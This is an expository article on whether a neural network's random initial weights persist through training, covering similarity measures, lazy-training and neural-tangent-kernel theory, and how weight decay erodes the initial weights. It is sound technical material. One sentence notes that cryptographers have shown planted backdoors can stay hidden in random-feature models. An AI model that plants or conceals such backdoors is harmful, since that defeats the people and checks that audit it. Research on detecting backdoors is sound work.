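# How much of a neural network's initialization persists after training, and why it matters

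## What it means for initialization to persist

A neural network's initialization is the set of values its weights hold before training. These values are nearly always random, and training then adjusts them, often over hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers have looked for traces of the initialization in different ways. Some find that trained weights are still close to their initial values, while others find that a network's accuracy no longer depends on how it began. Both can be right about the same network, because "persists" has at least four meanings in this literature.

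### Weights, random starts and training

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The weights between two layers form a matrix with one row for each receiving unit. Large language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, have billions of weights.

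The starting weights have to differ. If every weight in the network began at the same value, all the hidden units in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same corrections, so they would stay identical. Drawing the weights at random is an easy way to prevent this. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, remark that the choice between a uniform and a bell-shaped distribution seems to matter little, but the scale of the numbers does matter.

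One standard rule for the scale comes from Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. They worked with a linear approximation, in which each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n·Var(w), where n is the number of units feeding the layer and Var(w) is the variance of its weights. The rule in common use at the time made that product one third, so five layers would shrink the variance to 1/243 of its original value. To keep the signal steady on its way forward, the product must equal 1. The corrections that travel backward through the network during training need the same condition, but with n counted on the layer's output side. Both conditions can hold exactly only if the two sides have equal width, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

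Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Drawing each weight uniformly between −√6/√(n_in + n_out) and +√6/√(n_in + n_out) gives this variance. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the initial weights lie between about −0.077 and 0.077.

A pseudorandom number generator computes the initial weights from a single number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same initial weights. Many training programs also use the seed to shuffle the data, so two runs with different seeds may differ in the order of their training data as well as in their initial weights.

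Training uses gradient descent to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction: w ← w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Adam, a common alternative, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares. It uses these to scale each weight's step separately, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

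Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining starts with random weights and trains them on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the resulting weights further on narrower data, such as medical papers or examples of helpful answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in this process.

### Four things that can persist

The most literal claim is that each weight stays near its initial value, or at least keeps its sign. If w₀ is the list of initial weights and w is the list after training, the relative distance, ‖w − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖, is the length of the total change divided by the length of the initial list, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Jesus and colleagues use the root mean square deviation, which describes the typical change of one weight. Dividing it by the root mean square of the initial weights gives the relative distance.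 Cosine similarity, (w · w₀) / (‖w‖ ‖w₀‖), compares only the directions of the two lists. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) defines the sign flip ratio as the share of weights whose sign differs from their initial sign.

If w had nothing to do with w₀, the cosine would be close to 0 and about half the signs would differ. The relative distance would be about √2, or 1.41, if w and w₀ had equal length, because unrelated vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In a language model that Sakai and Ichikawa trained from scratch, the flip ratio rose early and then typically stayed well below 0.5. The signs in trained networks look almost exactly random on their own, so the saved initial weights are needed to see that most of them match their initial signs.

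Structure can survive too. The hidden units of a layer have no natural order: swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly the same function. The random draw nevertheless puts them in some order, and ordinary training has no step that rearranges them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models have a common origin. They pair each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs by the cosine similarity of their weights. Then they compute the Spearman rank correlation between this pairing and the plain order 1, 2, 3 and so on:

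r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is how many places unit i's partner is out of position. If every unit pairs with its own counterpart, r is 1. Unrelated models produce a random pairing, so r is near 0 and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random weights. At four checkpoints, the test on their weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so training on shared data had not made the units line up.

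A third, much weaker claim is that the seed leaves a statistical trace in the outputs. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, gave 10,000 random token sequences to a small language model before and after training, and compared how the two versions ranked those sequences by the probability of particular tokens. Kendall's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement as the share of input pairs that the two versions order alike minus the share they order differently. For independently initialized models, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found correlations scattered around zero in a bell curve. The trained model's average correlation with its own untrained version was about 0.006, which means they agreed on roughly 503 pairs in every 1,000, where chance gives 500. A user is very unlikely to notice this difference, but the correlation stayed above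 the random baseline throughout training.

Finally, a network's behaviour may depend on where it started. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, call this initialization memory and propose a way to measure it. They trained image classifiers from random weights at 25 scales, averaged test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. The difference was 26.5 percentage points for plain SGD with a low learning rate and a batch size of 128. It was 4.3 points for Adam in the same setting, and 0.0 for a well-tuned SGD recipe. Because the measure averages over seeds, it misses differences between them. A recipe with no initialization memory in this sense might still leave the kind of trace that Tong and colleagues detected.

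A trained model can also depend on its initialization without resembling it. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) reports that generated text can reveal which model wrote it even among models with the same training data, and that a different random seed can be enough to produce the difference. This could happen even if neither model resembled its own untrained version.

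| What persists | Measure | Start fully preserved | Unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of single weights | Relative distance | 0 | About 1.41 at equal length |
| Direction of the whole list of weights | Cosine similarity | 1 | About 0 |
| Signs of single weights | Sign flip ratio | 0 | 0.5 |
| Order of hidden units | Spearman correlation of matched units | 1 | About 0 |
| Trace of the seed in outputs | Kendall correlation | 1 | About 0 |
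| Dependence of accuracy on initial scale | Spread of test accuracy | No fixed value | Not a pairwise measure; 0 if the scale has no effect |

The baseline of 0 for the cosine applies to weights scattered evenly around zero, but real models also contain other parameters. Li and colleagues compared all the parameters of small language models from different seeds and found cosines of 0.30 and 0.33. This is probably because the multipliers in normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, usually start at 1 whatever the seed. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore poor evidence that two models share an origin until someone has run the same calculation on models known to be unrelated.

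### A worked example with six weights

Suppose a layer has two hidden units with three incoming weights each. Random initialization gives unit A the weights (0.50, −0.40, 0.30) and unit B the weights (0.05, 0.05, −0.05). After training, A has (0.60, −0.50, 0.20) and B has (−0.05, 0.15, −0.10).

The six changes are 0.10, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.05. Their squares add up to 0.0525 and the squares of the initial weights to 0.5075, so the relative distance is √(0.0525/0.5075) = 0.32. The products of each initial weight and its trained value add up to 0.57. The lists of initial and trained weights have lengths 0.712 and 0.828, so the cosine is 0.57/(0.712 × 0.828) = 0.97. One weight in six changed sign, a flip ratio of 0.17. By all three measures, this layer has stayed fairly close to its initialization.

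Other changes from the same start make the measures disagree:

| Change to the initial weights | Relative distance | Cosine | Sign flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training described above | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Reverse the signs of B's weights, leave A alone | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Double every weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swap A and B | 1.44 | −0.04 | 0.67 |

Reversing B puts the flip ratio exactly at its chance value, but the cosine stays at 0.97 because the reversed weights are small. Small weights are also the most likely to flip in practice because, as Sakai and Ichikawa point out, when each training step is small, a weight can change sign only by passing close to zero. Doubling moves the weights a long way without changing their direction, and a normalization layer placed directly afterwards would cancel the effect. The swap is the most misleading case because its distance and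 cosine are about what two unrelated networks would show, yet the network computes the same function as before if the outgoing weights are swapped too.

*Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) describes a real case of such disagreement. Training could flip the signs of weights but had to leave their sizes at the initial random values, so comparing sizes alone would show no change. The resulting image classifiers did at least as well as conventionally trained ones.

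How close the weights stay to their initial values also doesn't determine what a network does. In lazy training, the weights barely move while the outputs change a great deal. Conversely, Jesus and colleagues stamped a letter into a network's initial weights and could still see it after 1,000 passes through the data, although it made no difference to how well the network trained.

Six weights are too few for the chance baselines to be very informative. The cosine between two random lists of six numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.4. For lists of a million numbers, the typical difference is about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.01 between two such lists would be overwhelming evidence of a connection, even though the lists would be barely similar.

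### Random initialization and starting checkpoint

Each of these measures needs a starting point, and the literature often uses "initialization" for both random weights and weights that have already been trained. Glorot and Bengio already described unsupervised pre-training, an early method of preparing weights on unlabelled data, as "a particular form of initialization". In the formal set-up of Zhu and colleagues, training begins from initial parameters that may be either random numbers or the weights of a base model. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the question of persistence is different. A starting checkpoint, meaning trained weights from which further training begins, already contains the results of pretraining, so what survives fine-tuning is largely something the network learned.

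Fine-tuning also involves much less training than pretraining. Li and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with three fine-tuned versions and found cosine similarities between their weights and the original's of 0.998 to 1.000. The longest of these fine-tuning runs used 1.8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the roughly 2 trillion used in pretraining. These cosines don't show how far Llama-2-7B had moved from its own random initial weights. Measuring that would require a copy of the model from before pretraining.

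Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *SeedPrints*, similarly argue that earlier evaluations of methods for tracing a model's origin may have given "a false sense of safety", because they mostly looked at models after fine-tuning, where detection is considerably easier. They tested four existing methods on the harder task of linking a trained model to its own random initialization, and none could reliably tell the right seed from the wrong ones.

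Evidence from checkpoints still has some bearing on random initialization. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model also share its initial random weights, so a test that classifies them as related is correct whether it detects traces of those weights or of the pretraining that followed. A positive result alone doesn't show which it detected. Distinguishing the two requires keeping the untrained weights for comparison or training models that differ only in their initial random weights.

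## Why training can end close to where it began

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which part of the starting point provably survives training. The model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, x · w. If it has more weights than training examples, infinitely many values of w usually fit the data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. Much of the theory of wide neural networks is about when they behave like this model.

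### Linear regression with more weights than data

Let X be a matrix whose N rows are the training inputs, y the list of their targets, and w the weights. The loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², and its gradient, Xᵀ(Xw − y), is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its current error. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, and never in a direction perpendicular to all of them.

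Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, use this fact to work out where training ends. The errors r = Xw − y follow the rule r ← (I − ηXXᵀ)r, so with a small enough learning rate they shrink by at least a constant factor per step and approach zero, as long as no training input is a combination of the others. Now split the initial weights into a part made of training inputs and a part perpendicular to them. The first part must end at the only combination of training inputs that fits the targets, X⁺y, where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. The second part never changes. The end point is therefore

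w_end = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀

where the matrix I − X⁺X removes everything from w₀ except its perpendicular part. This is also the solution nearest to w₀. Any other solution differs from it by a perpendicular vector, which only adds distance.

A linear model starts with weights (3, −1) and trains on a single example, x = (1, 1), with target 4. The prediction is 2, the error is −2, and the gradient is (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step adds 0.5 to both weights, which gives (3.5, −0.5) and a prediction of 3. Each further step halves the error, and the weights approach (4, 0). The difference between the two weights stays 4 throughout, because every step adds the same amount to both. If the weights start at (0, 0), they approach (2, 2) instead.

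Both solutions predict 4 on the training example. On the new input (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the training example, they predict 4 and 0, the same values as before training. In this case the starting point persists in both the weights and the behaviour, and further training on the same example would not change that.

The perpendicular part, which survives training, can be large. If p weights start with independent random values of equal variance, this part contains on average (p − N)/p of their squared length, where N is the number of training examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, that is 90%.

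*Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step also converges to the solution nearest the start, since each step still moves along a training input. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) treats this as a form of implicit regularization, meaning a preference among solutions that isn't written into the loss, because gradient descent never increases the part of the weights that the data leave untouched. But it never reduces that part either. In linear regression, starting at zero would eliminate it, but a deep network can't start at zero because its initial weights have to differ from one another.

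The weights also stay close to their starting values for a long time along directions in which the training inputs vary little. XᵀX has a small eigenvalue λ along such a direction, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is one millionth, about 90% of the distance remains after 100,000 steps. A large data set may vary at least slightly in every direction and still have many directions with eigenvalues this small.

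### A deep network as a linear model

A network's output is not linear in its weights, but any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. If f(x; w) is the network's output on input x, then near the initial weights

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w, so fitting it is linear regression with ∇f(x; w₀) in place of the input x. The conclusion also carries over: training leaves unchanged whatever part of w₀ is perpendicular to the gradients of the training examples.

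Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the quantity that governs this kind of learning. Suppose gradient descent takes a small step on one training example x′, where the output is off by e. The weights change by −ηe∇f(x′), so the output on another input x changes by about −ηe∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). The inner product in this expression is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

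Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

A large value means that a step on x′ changes the output for x a lot. In the regression example, Θ between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, so the prediction on (1, −1) never changed.

In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, the kernel at initialization depends only on the network's depth, its activation function (the simple function that each unit applies) and the variance of the initial weights, not on the random draw. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant during training. In a small experiment, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel of networks with 500 units per layer but barely changed it in networks with 10,000.

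With a constant kernel and a squared loss, Jacot and colleagues could write down the function that the network computes at the end of training. For a single output it is

f_end(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)]

where f₀ is the function before training and X now stands for the set of training inputs. This has the same two parts as the regression formula. The first depends only on the data and the kernel. The bracket is what remains of the random function that the network computed before training. It is zero on every training example and usually not zero elsewhere, so networks from different seeds agree on the training data and disagree away from it.

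In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. The average and spread of the networks' outputs followed the formulas closely throughout training.

The formulas also predict which parts of the initial function disappear first. The error along each eigenvector of the kernel decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108. The error along the first eigenvector, which is almost the same for every image, therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the error along the second. If training stops early, the slower components still contain much of the initial function.

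### Why wide networks move so little

The linear approximation is only useful if the weights stay close enough to w₀ for it to hold. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢφ(bᵢ · x)

where φ is the activation function and the initial weights are random numbers of typical size 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at about the same size whatever the width. It also makes the derivative of the output with respect to each aᵢ about 1/√n in size. The squares of these n derivatives add up to a number that doesn't grow or shrink with n.

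To change the output by 1, the list of weights therefore has to move a distance of about 1, regardless of width. Gradient descent spreads this movement over all n units, so each aᵢ changes by only about 1/√n. Since the list starts with a length of about √n, it moves by about 1/√n of its initial length, or roughly 10% for 100 units and 1% for 10,000. In a deeper network, the matrix between two hidden layers contains n² weights and has an initial length of about n, so its relative change falls as 1/n.

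Lee and colleagues observed both rates when they trained networks with three hidden layers, at a range of widths n, on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers fell as 1/√n, and the relative change in the layers between them fell as 1/n. They also proved that the gap between a wide network's output and its linearized version's output stays of order 1/√n throughout training if the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel.

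More training data works against this. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the network and its linearization shrank with width but grew with the size of the training set. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for non-linear models helps explain why. They stack the gradients of the training examples into a matrix and assume that, near the start, its singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions) stay between s_min and s_max. If the gradients also don't change too quickly, gradient descent fits the data perfectly, and the weights travel a total distance of at most 4‖f₀(X) − y‖/s_min. The initial error ‖f₀(X) − y‖ grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. Adding examples also can't raise s_min or lower s_max, so the weights may have to travel farther, and the linear approximation has to hold over a larger region.

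The same theorem gives a weaker version of the regression result. The final weights lie at most 4·s_max/s_min times as far from the start as the nearest perfect solution. If s_max/s_min is large, training may end much farther from the start than that solution.

### Output scale and lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that width is not the underlying cause of this behaviour. They define lazy training as training in which the network and its linearized version follow nearly the same path until the end. All models do this for the first few steps, so the behaviour needs explaining only when it continues after the loss has fallen a long way.

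Their criterion compares two effects of a single gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradients of the output. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially while the gradients hardly change. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Df contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and D²f the second derivatives, both at initialization. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α. Since the first derivatives appear squared in the denominator, κ falls as 1/α, provided that the initial error does not grow. Chizat and colleagues ensure this by making the initial output zero.

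A model with one weight shows how scaling up the output can make training lazy without any increase in width. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, where the output is 0, and set the target to 3. If α = 1, κ is 1.5. The weight moves from 1 to 2 and the slope of the output doubles, while the linearized model ends at 2.5. If α = 100, κ is 0.015. The weight moves only to 1.0149 and the slope rises by 1.5%, while the linearized model ends at 1.0150.

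Whether width makes training lazy depends on the factor α(m) that multiplies the sum of the units' contributions. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). With the usual factor of 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows. With 1/m, the second term stays at 1 and the units keep moving however wide the layer is. At initialization, the units' random contributions mostly cancel, so under the 1/√m factor their scaled sum has a size of about 1. But if all m units shift slightly in a helpful direction, the changes add up and can move the output by about √m times the shift in each unit, so a tiny shift is enough. Under the 1/m factor, even a perfectly coordinated shift changes the output only by about as much as each unit moves.

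Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a larger α. In a network with q layers, no biases and ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^q, so a three-layer network's output grows eightfold.

Lee and colleagues attribute linearization to width rather than parameterization, because it occurs under two conventions, one with explicit 1/√n factors and one without. But networks train identically under the two conventions once the learning rates are adjusted for width, and neither convention includes the smaller output factor that Chizat and colleagues used to avoid laziness. The claim therefore holds for these two conventions but not for wide networks in general.

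### Do lazy networks explain deep learning?

Chizat and colleagues doubted that lazy training could explain why neural networks work well. In one experiment, a network was trained to reproduce the outputs of another network, which had three hidden units, on inputs of 100 numbers. With the 1/√m factor, the trained network generalized worse as it grew wider, whereas its test error stayed close to zero with 1/m.

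They then trained two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, multiplying the classifiers' outputs by ten million to make the training lazy.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
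| Wide ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Lazy training also did worse than a linear classifier on random features, which had reached 84.2% accuracy in earlier work. A random-feature model keeps its first layer at random values and trains only the output layer. Cryptographers have since used such models to prove that planted backdoors can stay hidden.

The low training accuracies complicate the comparison because part of the gap comes from slow optimization. These networks had enough weights to fit every training image, but their linearized versions learned some directions so slowly that training stalled. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%, still well below the accuracy of standard training.

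Lee and colleagues were more optimistic about the linear theory. They trained a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearized version. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in this linear regime, though they thought some layers of modern networks might be far from it. The two results are compatible, because Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard random initialization become lazy if they are wide enough, but claim that the networks that perform well are not close to that limit.

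Later work on larger models mostly supports them. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares language models trained by different optimizers from the same initialization and reports that the weights and internal representations were already far from their initial values after 5,000 steps. Lazy training therefore can't fully explain those runs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that initialization scale, learning rate and width together determine which regime an infinitely wide network is in.

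Exact theory does not yet cover this. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves results about transformers, the architecture behind language models, but only for weights that stay in a small ball around the initialization. Extending the results beyond that ball would require an equation for how the kernel changes during training, a description of its final form, and error bounds for learning with a changing kernel. None of these is settled for transformers with several layers.

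### Small weight changes can transform a layer

Lazy training keeps a network's weights close to their initial values, but finding them close doesn't show that training was lazy. The network can learn entirely new internal representations while its weights stay close, because the usual measures of distance count every direction equally and only a few matter for the data.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs might start with independent random weights of variance 1/4096. The Frobenius norm of its weight matrix, which is the length used in the relative distance and the cosine, is then about 64. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector, is only about 2. For a random matrix with m rows, n columns and entries of standard deviation σ, the spectral norm is about σ(√m + √n), which here is (64 + 64)/64 = 2. A typical input vector keeps roughly its original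 length.

Suppose training adds a matrix of rank 16, which acts on only 16 independent directions of the input and doubles lengths in each. Its spectral norm is 2, equal to that of the initial matrix. Its Frobenius norm is 2 × √16 = 8, an eighth of the initial matrix's 64.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Relative distance | 0.125 |
| Cosine similarity with the initial weights | At least 0.992 |
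| Sign flip ratio, if the changes are unrelated to the initial weights | About 0.04 |
| Spectral norm of the change relative to the initial matrix | 1 |
| Change in the output for a random input | About 0.125 of its original length |
| Change in the output for an input in the 16 directions | About 2 times its original length |

For inputs in the 16 directions, the contribution from training is about twice as long as that from the initial weights, even though the layer's weights have hardly changed overall.

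Training tends to update weights only in the directions that matter. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so it has rank one and acts only on that input. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, studied updates averaged over many examples. They measured how many directions an update effectively uses by its stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. In networks with 300 units per layer, the stable rank stayed below 10 even for large batches, where it could have reached 300. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) reports that the signals passing between layers also have low stable rank throughout training, so the inputs to each layer are concentrated in a few directions too.

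Yang and colleagues use this to say when a wide network learns features, meaning that its internal representations change substantially in training. They ask for the numbers in each hidden layer to have a typical size that does not depend on width, and for a training step to change them by an amount that does not depend on width either. This happens if the spectral norms of both the weight matrix and its update scale as

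√(n_out / n_in)

where n_out and n_in are the numbers of outputs and inputs of the layer. For a square matrix, both norms should stay constant as the layer widens. The Frobenius norm of the initial weights meanwhile grows as √n, so an update of fixed rank becomes relatively smaller even though its effect does not. The scaling that Jacot and colleagues used fails the condition because its updates shrink in spectral norm as well. Yang and colleagues add that rescaling the output, with a matching change to the learning rate, restores feature learning, which agrees with Chizat and colleagues' account.

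They tested the difference by training three-layer networks with 16 to 4,096 units per hidden layer on 200 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Under the feature-learning scaling, the relative changes in the hidden representations and in spectral norm stayed roughly constant as width increased, while the relative change in Frobenius norm fell. Under the lazy scaling, the representations and the spectral norm changed less as the networks widened. A small relative distance at one width can therefore occur in either regime. Jesus and colleagues found most weights of their wider networks close to their initial values, but one would have to compare the hidden representations before and after training to tell whether those networks were lazy.

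More recent work has extended the spectral condition and found some of its limits. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies it to language-model training. *GQA-μP* (2026) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for feature learning, and proposes using the stronger condition as the definition of feature learning. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) notes that norms alone do not guarantee a change in the representations. An update with a large spectral norm has no effect on an input outside the directions it acts on, and several changes can cancel. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) recommends checking the hidden units directly by comparing the size of their signals across networks of different widths.

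The calculation also assumes that the total change over training has rank 16. Yang and colleagues measured the rank of single updates, and their full training runs used only 200 images. Over hundreds of thousands of steps on varied text, updates may point in many directions and add up to a matrix of much higher rank. If a change with spectral norm 2 acted equally strongly on all 4,096 directions, its Frobenius norm would be 128, twice that of the initial weights. If it were also unrelated to those weights, the cosine would fall to about 0.45. A high cosine after long training therefore tells us about the kind of change, but it doesn't show that the change was unimportant.

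### Great width, small steps and no weight decay

The regression result and its extension to wide networks show that gradient descent has no general tendency to erase the initialization. It changes the weights only in directions that reduce the training error. If trained networks retain little of their initialization, either another part of training must have removed it, or the data must have left too few directions unchanged to preserve much of it.

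Language models may well be in the second situation. Llama-2-7B, for instance, was trained on almost 300 tokens per weight. If the gradients for those tokens covered every direction in weight space, the regression formula would have no perpendicular part. The initialization would then persist only in slowly learned directions, because training ended before they converged. The infinite-width theorems avoid this problem by holding the data set fixed while the network grows. They also give the rate at which the deviations shrink with width, but not the constants needed to tell whether a particular model is wide enough.

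The assumption of small steps matters even outside the lazy regime. Das and colleagues discuss a network with just two weights and the output abx, trained by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Here a² − b² never changes, because gradient flow on the squared loss changes a² and b² at the same rate. With x = 1 and a target of 4, a start at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (2, 2), while a start at (4, −1) ends at (4, 1). The first pair moves 19 times its initial length, which is far from lazy training, but its a² − b² is still 0.

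The two trained networks compute 4x on every input, so their initialization affects their final weights but not their behaviour. In the regression example, though, two models with the same training error gave different outputs on a new input. A conserved quantity therefore matters only if the output on new inputs depends on it.

With steps of ordinary size, a² − b² is only approximately conserved. Das and colleagues prove how it changes in small linear networks and use the resulting formulas as an unproven guide for the image classifiers in their experiments. Weight decay reduces what remains of the initialization more directly, because it shrinks every weight at every step, including the part that no training example affects. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) gives a theory in which weight decay also moves networks out of the lazy regime after they have fitted their training data.

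## What makes training forget its starting point

Weight decay removes the initial weights at a rate that depends only on the training recipe, so one can calculate how much of them is left without looking at the data or the model. In its usual form, a training step with weight decay is

wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ)wₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, λ is the strength of the decay, and uₜ is the update that the optimizer computes from the gradients. AdamW, a standard optimizer for pretraining language models, is Adam with this kind of decay.

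### How much of the initial weights is left

Every step multiplies all that came before it by 1 − ηₜλ, including the initial weights w₀. After T steps, the weights are therefore

w_T = c·w₀ − (all the updates, each shrunk by the steps that followed it)

c = ∏(1 − ηₜλ) ≈ exp(−λ Σηₜ)

The approximation holds because ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small, and ηₜλ is usually far below 0.001. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) derives the same coefficient and approximates it from the average learning rate.

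*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a weight decay of λ = 0.1 as a kind of default in language-model pretraining. A common schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. With a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the learning rate averages about 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, ignoring the short warm-up.

| Training steps | λ Σηₜ | Share of the initial weights left |
|---|---|---|
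| 20,000 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 500,000 | 8.25 | 0.03% |

The share halves about every 42,000 steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the longer run would use 2 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning barely changes the share. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would leave 99.8% of the starting checkpoint in place.

Even if only 0.03% of the initial weights w₀ remains, it may be detectable. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights ends training with the same norm it started with, and its updates are unrelated to w₀. The cosine similarity between its initial and final weights would then be about 0.00026, roughly 22 times the typical chance value for vectors with that many entries. In a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the typical chance value is 0.00024, so the same similarity would be indistinguishable from chance.

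Developers who tune weight decay for the lowest loss end up choosing c as well. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing this by the total number of steps gives a timescale

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the number of tokens per step and D the number of tokens in the whole run. Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights. The best τ followed a power law, 1.084 × (tokens per weight)^(−0.527).

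Their learning rate rose linearly and then fell linearly to zero, so it averaged half its peak. As they calculate τ from the peak, c is about exp(−1/(2τ)). The power law then implies the following values:

| Tokens per weight | Best τ | Share of the initial weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 80 | 0.11 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.066 | 0.05% |
| 1,280 | 0.025 | 0.0000002% |

About twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train small models well past this ratio because small models are cheaper to run, and a well-tuned model trained this way contains almost nothing of its initial weights in this direct sense. Bergsma and colleagues point out that runs with the same τ depend equally on their initial weights, whether they take 500 steps or 50,000.

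The moving-average picture also predicts which training data a finished model fits best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) plots a trained model's loss on its training batches in their original order. The timescale set by weight decay affected this curve far more than the timescales of Adam's running averages did. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses the same timescale to help predict the loss curves of models of different sizes.

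### What the coefficient leaves out

Some weights don't decay at all, so their c stays at 1. According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), the developers of the language model OLMo 2 applied weight decay to everything except the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token in the model. They exempted the embeddings for stability. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues exempted both the embeddings and the output layer.

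The embedding table can be a large part of a small model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers for each, it has 38.6 million entries, more than a third of a model with 111 million weights. If training applies no weight decay to the table and the output layer has its own weights, a token that never occurs in the training text keeps its exact random initial embedding.

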